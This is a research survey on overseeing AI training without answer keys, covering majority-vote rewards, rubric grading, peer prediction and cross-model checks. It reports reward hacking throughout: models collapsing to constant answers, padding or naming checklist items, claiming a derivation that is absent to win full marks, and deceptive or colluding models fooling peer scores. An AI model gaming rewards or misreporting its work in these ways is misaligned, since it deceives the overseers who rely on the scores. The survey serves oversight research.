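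Agreement that rises unusually fast is the most direct sign of trouble. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 30 competition problems and found that its samples converged much faster when the reward came from majority votes than from true labels. Accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its ceiling. An overseer without an answer key can't make this comparison, but could estimate a normal rate from a similar task that has one. This sign can raise false alarms, since agreement also rises quickly on easy questions. In the run on the easiest third of DAPO, the reward soon settled at around 0.9 and accuracy held up. The sign can also miss a minority of questions where the model settles on wrong answers while the average looks normal.

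Another sign is a sudden jump in how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's. In the DAPO run, the jump appeared just as accuracy began to fall, so it may come too late to do more than help the overseer choose which saved version of the model to restore. It would probably not reveal a slow loss of accuracy on individual questions.

The overseer can check whether answers still depend on the question by counting how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions, or by changing a number in a problem and asking again. Either test would have exposed the models that answered only 0 or 1. But both would miss wrong answers that change with the question. A model might have settled on a different wrong answer to each question, or its answers might share a mistake that larger batches can't cancel, such as always forgetting to convert minutes to hours.

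Comparing the reasoning with the final answer would have caught the sucrose example. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They measure whether each stage of the reasoning makes the model's final answer more likely than the other answers it has sampled. In correct solutions, the final answer tends to become the most likely one early and remain so, while in wrong solutions the most likely answer keeps changing for longer. The measure would miss an argument that proceeds steadily from a false assumption to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues use the measure as a reward, but a developer who does that can no longer treat it as an independent warning.

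Lin and colleagues recommend watching the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It tended to rise early in training and then fall before accuracy did. For the Llama model on the 500 problems, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had fallen. With a training method that used the flip rate to hold back risky updates, that model got worse on 28.0% of questions, down from 60.2%.

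A falling flip rate can also mean that the model is settling on right answers, so the overseer can't use it to measure accuracy. If a wrong answer leads from the start, the majority may never flip. If the reasoning behind that answer is also coherent, and the answer differs from those to other questions, none of these signs is likely to reveal the error.

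## Grading against a rubric that does not contain the answer

Majority voting can't grade medical advice, essays or most research summaries, because two answers rarely match word for word. An overseer can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one at a time. For advice about a sick child, the rubric replaces the hard question "Is this good advice?" with several easier ones, such as whether the reply asks the child's age and whether it explains when to call an ambulance. A judge that could not have written the advice can still answer many of these. But correctness may be as hard to check as ever, even when the rubric lists it as a criterion.

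### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the most it could earn:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. In training, this score is the reward.

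Suppose the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood falls from 80 to 20 milligrams per litre in six hours, and the question asks for the drug's half-life. The concentration has halved twice, so the half-life is three hours. An overseer grades the answers with this ten-point rubric:

- names the method (2)
- cites the data (2)
- explains the steps (3)
- states the limits of the estimate (1)
- gives the correct final value (2)

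One answer gives four hours for the concentration to drop from 80 to 40 milligrams per litre, based on a fall of 10 every hour. It names this method, cites both measurements, explains each step, and includes a warning that two measurements are very few. A judge that can check only form gives it 8 points, withholding the two for a value it can't confirm. If the judge also believes the value, the answer gets 10. The reply "three hours", with no explanation, is correct but gets only 2. Training on these scores would teach a model to write answers like the first one, even though it is wrong.

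The overseer could make the final value a required criterion, so an answer that fails it scores 0. The table compares the average scores of the fluent wrong answer and an equally well-written correct one. The second row uses the error rates of the invented judge from the first section.

| Judge | Correct answer, points summed | Wrong answer, points summed | Correct answer, value required | Wrong answer, value required |
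|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right about the value | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of correct values and 40% of wrong ones | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9 | 4 |
| Accepts 90% of both | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9 | 9 |

When the points are summed, the average difference between the two answers is 2J, where J is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate on the final value. Requiring the value raises the difference to 10J, which is a large improvement if the judge can check the value at all, but no improvement if J is zero. The requirement also lowers the score of a correct answer from 8 to 0 when the judge wrongly rejects its value. An overseer should therefore measure the judge's error rates on a criterion before making it required.

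### Rubrics written with and without the answer

If the last criterion reads "gives a half-life of three hours", the judge's work becomes much easier because it only has to compare two numbers. But the overseer has then put part of the answer key in the rubric, so the judge is no longer grading without one.

Some influential experiments used rubrics that contain the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reference answer to each question and had them write 7 to 20 criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. A criterion requires the response to recommend the reference answer, about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A judge can apply that criterion without knowing any medicine, but will reject a better dose if the reference is wrong.

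Gunjal and colleagues also tested rubrics written without a reference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and evaluated it on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health advice. In the rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
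| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference | 35.9% |

The rubric written without a reference did much better than a plain score, and about as well as a score given with the reference. This is good evidence that dividing up the question helps even without a reference answer. The size of the gain is less certain, because HealthBench also grades with lists of criteria and so favours a model trained to satisfy them. In the main evaluations, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would look better than it was.

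A rubric written without the answer can also contain a mistake. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that call for a conclusion the evidence can't support. One task was to give a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based on documents that reported no prevention trials. The model that wrote the rubric took the absence of trials to mean a probability of zero, so its criterion for the probability gave full marks to "0.0%". An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no basis for a figure scored 36.

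Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models on 150 such tasks. An answer that broke the rules of evidence scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on the model that wrote the rubric. This never happened on 45 of the hardest tasks when the rubrics were based on a hidden statement of what the evidence allowed, but the same statement defined what counted as a violation, which partly guaranteed that result. The study is much stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs, because the failure rates depend heavily on the model doing the final check. With the rubrics, answers and scores held fixed, changing the checker's configuration moved one rubric writer's failure rate on the hard tasks from 33% to 76%.

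### How well judges agree with physicians

Even with a good rubric, the judge has to decide whether each answer meets each criterion. HealthBench provides a large public check of these decisions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

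Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI released for checking judges. They cite OpenAI's result that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians and agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. Later checks are mixed. On the same physician verdicts, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians themselves. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports 0.667 to 0.674 for English-language judges on 52 of the original conversations, and 0.728 for the physicians.

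Matching the physicians is a modest achievement, since they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. An overseer can therefore reduce disagreement a little by supplying the missing context, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context explains only about 3% of the disagreement.

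The physicians' verdicts also cover only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, a tiny part of the benchmark's list. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on these general criteria and more lenient on those written for a single conversation. So a judge that agrees with physicians on the general criteria may still be too lenient on the specific ones.

A rubric gives every judge the same standard, but it may not make the judges interchangeable. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with judges of different sizes, the models' scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.254 without rubrics and from 0.250 to 0.279 with them. Rubrics improved scores with every judge, but only narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 0.034 to 0.029.

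Judges using a rubric can still reward length, even though it is rarely one of the criteria, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy each one. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a small model on human-written rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares pairs of answers. Its win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but its length-corrected win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so longer answers may account for almost all of the apparent improvement.

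### When training raises the score and lowers the quality

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rubric score can mislead. The judge can credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

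With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's gain in reward was credit it hadn't earned. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

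The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts, credited a point that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often. Splitting multi-part criteria should prevent some of these mistakes.

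But the better judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault.

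Judges without a rubric are not the ground truth either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had two models compare answers from before and after rubric training, without a rubric. On medical questions, both usually preferred the earlier answers. On science questions, one preferred the earlier answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. On writing tasks, both overwhelmingly preferred the later answers. The evidence that rubric training does harm is therefore strongest in medicine, and an overseer shouldn't assume that results in one subject hold in others.

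### Stopping easy points from replacing essential ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the medical failure to adding up rubric points. In its experiment, training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised the model's coverage, meaning its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness was its score on general physician criteria that training had not used, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both general criteria for that case.

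The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. As in the half-life example, a model could leave out the answer and make up the lost points elsewhere.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that the judge gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop from the untrained model's score. Rewriting the groups and giving each a condition that voids its credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Having the judge give one overall score for the original list did about as well, at 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, so length alone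 didn't cause the drop.

None of these changes came close to restoring the original 54.1. Summing is therefore only part of the problem, and Mahmoud and colleagues could be right that the rubrics omit important faults. Grouping could also bring back the judge's error of crediting a criterion when only some of its parts hold. An overseer could avoid this by having the judge check each part separately and a program award the points only if all of them hold. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* didn't test this, because its judge gave one verdict for each group.

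### Criteria that penalise errors

Adding missing faults to a rubric may not help. Gunjal and colleagues included pitfalls in their rubrics, but their model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether they kept those criteria or removed them. They suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes will matter.

For example, an overseer who anticipated the mistake in the half-life question could add a five-point deduction to the rubric for assuming that the concentration falls by the same amount every hour. Even a weak judge could recognise that assumption, and the wrong answer's score would drop from 8 to 3. A general deduction for "any factual error" covers mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it works only if the judge can find them. The conditions that voided whole groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were harder to offset than an ordinary deduction, yet they raised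 appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which could be chance with three training runs.

### Changing the rubric during training

Rezaei and colleagues added criteria to the rubric during training, after mistakes appeared. At each step, another model, o3-mini, compared eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% with fixed rubrics to 55.0%, but after correction for length the gain was much smaller, from 28.0% to 30.4%. On a difficult science exam with known answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. New criteria can catch padding and other visible tricks, but a model comparing two answers will miss an error that it believes or that both answers share.

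In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a less resource-intensive remedy: leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is included. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model on questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the training judge's score for medical answers rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

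Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It raised the peak scores only slightly, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. An overseer who can have a better judge grade a sample during training could get much of the same benefit by stopping at the peak.

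Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. An overseer could use the signal to decide when to run a closer check.

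Other researchers change the criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects before training starts. Both depend on noticing the defects in the criteria.

### Asking for quotations

A model can also earn points by telling the judge that it deserves them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built this weakness into the reward with a bonus for self-praise. The score of a small model trained on HealthBench rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the ordinary reward, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus.

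The habit can also develop without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to imitate answers that a stronger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it on rubric scores. When asked to derive a physics formula, the model wrote that its answer contained the full derivation and met the rubric's criteria, but it did not include the derivation. The judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for similar language. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

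For their final tests, the researchers used a stricter procedure. The judge had to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. An overseer can easily automate that check, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge gave credit because of the quoted passage. *MetaRubric* found that a judge may still credit a criterion after the researchers delete the supporting content. An overseer could test for this by deleting the quoted passage from a few answers and grading them again, provided that the point doesn't appear elsewhere in the answer.

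Requiring the judge to quote the answer it is grading prevents credit for missing content, but it doesn't show that the content is true. In the half-life example, the judge can accurately quote "four hours" and still award the two points for a wrong answer. To catch that error, the overseer needs a judge that can do the calculation, or a program that does it for the judge.

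## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what another reporter said about the same question. This is easier for the judge than applying a rubric, because nobody has to decide whether either answer is correct. The overseer doesn't need an answer key, but does need at least two reporters who have considered the question separately.

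### Paying people for honest reports

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) is about how to pay customers for honest product ratings when no outside fact can settle whether a rating is right. The obvious scheme, paying each rater for matching the next one, can reward raters for lying.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a poor one pleases 45%, so 65% are pleased overall. A buyer who has a bad experience will think less of the product, but she should still give the next buyer a 54% chance of being pleased. If she is paid only when her answer matches that buyer's, she should say she was pleased.

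Miller and colleagues instead pay her for the prediction that her report implies. The operator uses her report to calculate how likely the next buyer is to be pleased, then pays her the logarithm of the probability assigned to what that buyer says. A report of a bad experience implies a 54% chance that the next buyer is pleased, and a report of a good one implies 71%. She believes the chance is 54%, so she does best if the operator uses that number. Her expected score is −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. The operator can add a constant to make the payments positive without changing her incentive.

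Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, because a rater who expects the others to be honest can't gain by lying. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the operator's probabilities. If she knows something about the product that the operator doesn't, she may distort her report to correct for it.

The operator also has to know in advance how often good and poor products please people. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed that requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted. Suppose 30% of reviewers say that a proof has a gap, when the average prediction was 20%. Saying "gap" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. Saying "no gap" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, although most reviewers said it. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

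The method assumes that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do. Someone in a minority should therefore still expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. This removes the pull towards the majority that affects a plain vote, but the argument holds only for a large group whose members start from the same beliefs.

### What the score rewards

The version that researchers now use with language models is

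$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log P(\text{other answer})$$

The first term is the payment in the product example. The second subtracts the score the prediction would have received without the report, so a report that leaves the prediction unchanged scores 0. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats.

Suppose two reporters each say yes to half of a set of questions, and agree 80% of the time when both are honest. Without seeing one reporter's answer, the scorer gives the other's answer a probability of 0.5. When the two agree, the score is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. When they disagree, it is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, which is 0.19 nats. The table compares this with other ways of answering, assuming the scorer's probabilities match how the reporters behave.

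| What the reporters do | How often they agree | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 80% | 0.19 |
| One tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |
| Both reverse every answer | 80% | 0.19 |
| Both follow the same irrelevant cue | 100% | 0.69 |

The cue could be anything both reporters can see, such as whether the question has an even number of words. If both follow the cue and it gives yes half the time, each answer predicts the other perfectly and scores ln 2, the maximum for a yes-or-no question with even odds.

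The average score is the mutual information between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The score doesn't depend on why the answers are related. Honest reporters who looked at the same facts give related answers, but so do reporters who agreed on a code. If only one reporter reverses its answers and the scorer still assumes honesty, the expected score falls to −0.64. Once the scorer learns the pattern, one reporter's "no" predicts the other's "yes", and the score returns to 0.19.

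Reporters who make the same mistakes score as well as reporters who collude, even if they don't intend to. Two reporters who are each right about 89% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions and score 0.19. Two reporters who are each right only 70% of the time, but always make the same mistakes, will agree on every question and score 0.69, so an overseer who ranked the pairs by this score would choose the less accurate pair.

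Miller and colleagues list collusion among the limitations of their scheme, and Prelec's has the same problem. In a comment on the blog post *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010), a researcher argues that any scheme that scores people only against one another's reports lets them coordinate their lies. The payments can make honesty stable once everyone expects it, but something else has to create that expectation.

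### Using language models as reporters and scorers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the score to language models as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. One participant's answer becomes the source and another's becomes the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, assigns a probability to the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it.
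4. The source earns the increase in log probability.
5. The participants swap roles until each has been the source for all the others, and each participant's scores are averaged.

The expert takes the place of the judge but never evaluates whether an answer is correct. Its prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions without seeing each other's work. The prompt shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The researchers feed in Bob's actual answer and record the probability the expert assigns to each word.

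The answers were typically 300–1,000 words long, so the reasoning counts for much more than the final result. This lets the method score long arguments, which a majority vote can't compare. It also means a source could earn points for phrasing things the way the target does.

The main theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof treats a lie as a transformation of what the participant believes. By the data-processing inequality from the first section, transforming an answer can't add information about the other answers, so it can't raise the expected score.

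But some transformations, such as swapping yes and no, preserve all the information, so the best dishonest equilibrium may score exactly as high as the honest one. In the example, the shared cue scores higher than honesty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only participants who transform their own answers, not those who replace them with something else that all the participants can see. "Honest" here means only that a participant reports what it believes, so if every model has the same misconception, they all repeat it in the honest equilibrium.

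Real models don't have identical beliefs, so a second theorem draws each one's prior at random from the same population. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, because a lie designed to fit one expert's peculiar beliefs will not fit the rest. The theorem requires at least $N$ participants and $N$ experts, where

$$N = 16\,\frac{K}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}+\frac{K}{\epsilon}\right)$$

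$\epsilon$ is the most a participant can expect to gain by lying, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. $K$ is the sum of two limits, one on how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's and one on how far two models' probabilities for the same answer can differ.

If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $K$ and $\delta$ is 5%, the theorem's condition requires about 720 participants and 720 experts for a question with four options, and over 700,000 of each for free text of up to about 1,000 characters. Smaller pools may work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the experiments used only a handful of models at a time, so the theorem lends them little support.

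### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

Qiu and colleagues damaged a model and then tried to repair it using only peer prediction scores. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To create the repair data, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from 85 subject areas and instructed one copy to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the high-scoring ones.

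This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than choosing the pairs with an ordinary judge that rated each answer, even one with 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive because a model as small as SmolLM-135M could hardly have graded the answers itself.

The conditions were favourable, however. Three of the four participants were honest, so an answer that predicted the others was usually an honest one. The researchers also collected the scores before the repair began, so the model had no chance to discover a trick during training and be rewarded for repeating it. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model. The training seems to have restored knowledge that the damaged model still contained, which is easier than teaching a model to answer correctly about things it never learned.

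### Small experts and large liars

An ordinary judge becomes easier to fool as the models it grades become more capable, but Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction becomes harder to fool. They tested experts with 0.135 to 7 billion parameters on participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion. In each test, the participants were copies of one model, some prompted to be honest and others to deceive. The researchers measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest.

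The predictions improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and the method still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone barely needs a witness, so it matters little whether the witness lies. When the juror can't work it out, an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, so the difference between their scores grows.

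The trend isn't smooth, though. In another test, two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question, one honestly and one deceptively. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher (50% is chance).

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion parameters | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.1% |

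The smallest experts did best, but the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than chance, so an overseer can't choose an expert by size alone. Even the best expert favoured the liar on about one question in five, so the score is better for comparing models over many questions than for approving a single answer.

### How realistic the lies were

The researchers prompted the deceptive models to give false but extremely convincing answers to every question, then had a model remove any caveats or admissions from the text. A model with something to gain would probably lie more selectively and might choose lies that other models would also find natural.

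Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to lie. The small experts again did well. This is better evidence than the results with prompted lies, but MisleadLM had learned to mislead human raters, not to get high peer prediction scores with false answers. A harder test would be to train a model on the score itself for a long time and see whether it stayed truthful.

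Most wrong answers are honest mistakes, and the method was much worse at finding those. With four participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion one and −0.16 with a 7-billion one, so with the largest expert wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. When a 7-billion-parameter model acted as an ordinary judge, the correlation was 0.24.

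Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to a statistical artefact, since correctness has only two values while the score is continuous. This can't be the main reason. Even with this mismatch, the correlation would be about 0.80 if the scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It also can't turn a positive correlation negative.

The figures look better when averaged over whole subject areas. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Some of the positive correlation may come from easy subjects, where models agree with one another and are usually right. However, the more accurate model also tended to score higher when two models were compared on the same subjects. This evidence is more convincing because both models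 faced questions of the same difficulty.

In another test, the researchers wanted to assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. They used model size as a stand-in for quality, assuming, reasonably, that larger models in a family reason better. Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to outscore those with 70 billion, which outscored those with 8 billion. But larger models may also write fuller answers, which give the expert more information whether or not the reasoning is sound. The ranking by size therefore adds little to the comparisons with known accuracy.

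### When most of the participants lie

The theorems cover the case where one participant considers lying and the others are honest. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of liars among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single liar scored below the honest copies. When two or three copies lied, the liars scored higher, so an overseer relying on the scores would have picked the deceptive answers.

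The method worked better with a much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M. The honest copies still scored higher when two of the four participants lied, and the results were mixed when three did. With this expert, a participant that switched from honesty to lying while the others' answers stayed the same lowered its own score on the whole, even when most of the others were lying.

One possible reason is that a question has one right answer but many wrong ones, so liars who choose their lies separately may give different answers that don't predict each other well. The liars in this experiment had the same instructions but couldn't coordinate. Nobody tested models that had agreed on a particular false answer or on a code, which would remove that disadvantage.

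Honest copies of one model might also score well just because they write alike. A further experiment therefore used three honest and three deceptive models from three different families. Small experts still did well, and similarity to an honest majority can't explain that result.

An overseer can make deliberate coordination harder by running the models separately and not telling them which answers will be compared, but this does not help with mistakes they already share.

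### A second model's surprise

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, published in March 2026, uses a simpler idea, which needs no target. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model, the verifier, read the answer. They measure how surprised the verifier is, using its perplexity:

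$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), and $p$ is the probability the verifier assigned to that token given the text before it. If the first model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, a verifier that assigns a high probability to "1941" will assign a low one to "1942", and the verifier's perplexity will be high.

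This method is meant to catch confident wrong answers, which the answering model's own uncertainty can't reveal. On specialised exam questions, the verifier's surprise was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, averaged over 15 pairs of models. The answering model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time. On school mathematics, the figures were 62% and 58%. On trivia questions, the verifier's surprise was less useful than the answering model's own uncertainty.

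The method fails when the verifier has the same gaps as the model it checks. When one model checked another of almost the same accuracy on trivia questions, its surprise ranked right and wrong answers correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The first model's own uncertainty did so 85% of the time.

It is often better to have the second model answer the question itself and see whether the two answers match. On school mathematics, this identified errors far better than surprise did, at 90%, but on the exam questions it was only slightly better. It takes more compute, because the second model has to write an answer instead of just reading one, but it also gives the overseer an answer that the first model hasn't influenced.

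Gorbett and Jana tested only verifiers that were at least as accurate as the model they checked. Their results therefore don't support Qiu and colleagues' use of a weak model to check a strong one.

### Different models, same mistakes

All these methods work best when different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On a set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

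Some of these matches come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which might fool people too. But models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers and corrected for how often such models would agree by chance, and more capable models still made more similar mistakes.

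This similarity also distorts the verdicts of ordinary judges. Qwen2.5-72B, judging without an answer key, approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's received higher scores, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

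The models in those studies are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured how closely their errors were correlated. They convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

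The table gives results for the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies therefore protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Across all six frontier judges, errors were about as correlated between companies as among three Gemini models from Google. Adding the small models brought in more independent evidence, but they were wrong so often that the majority vote was less accurate than that of the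 three leading models.

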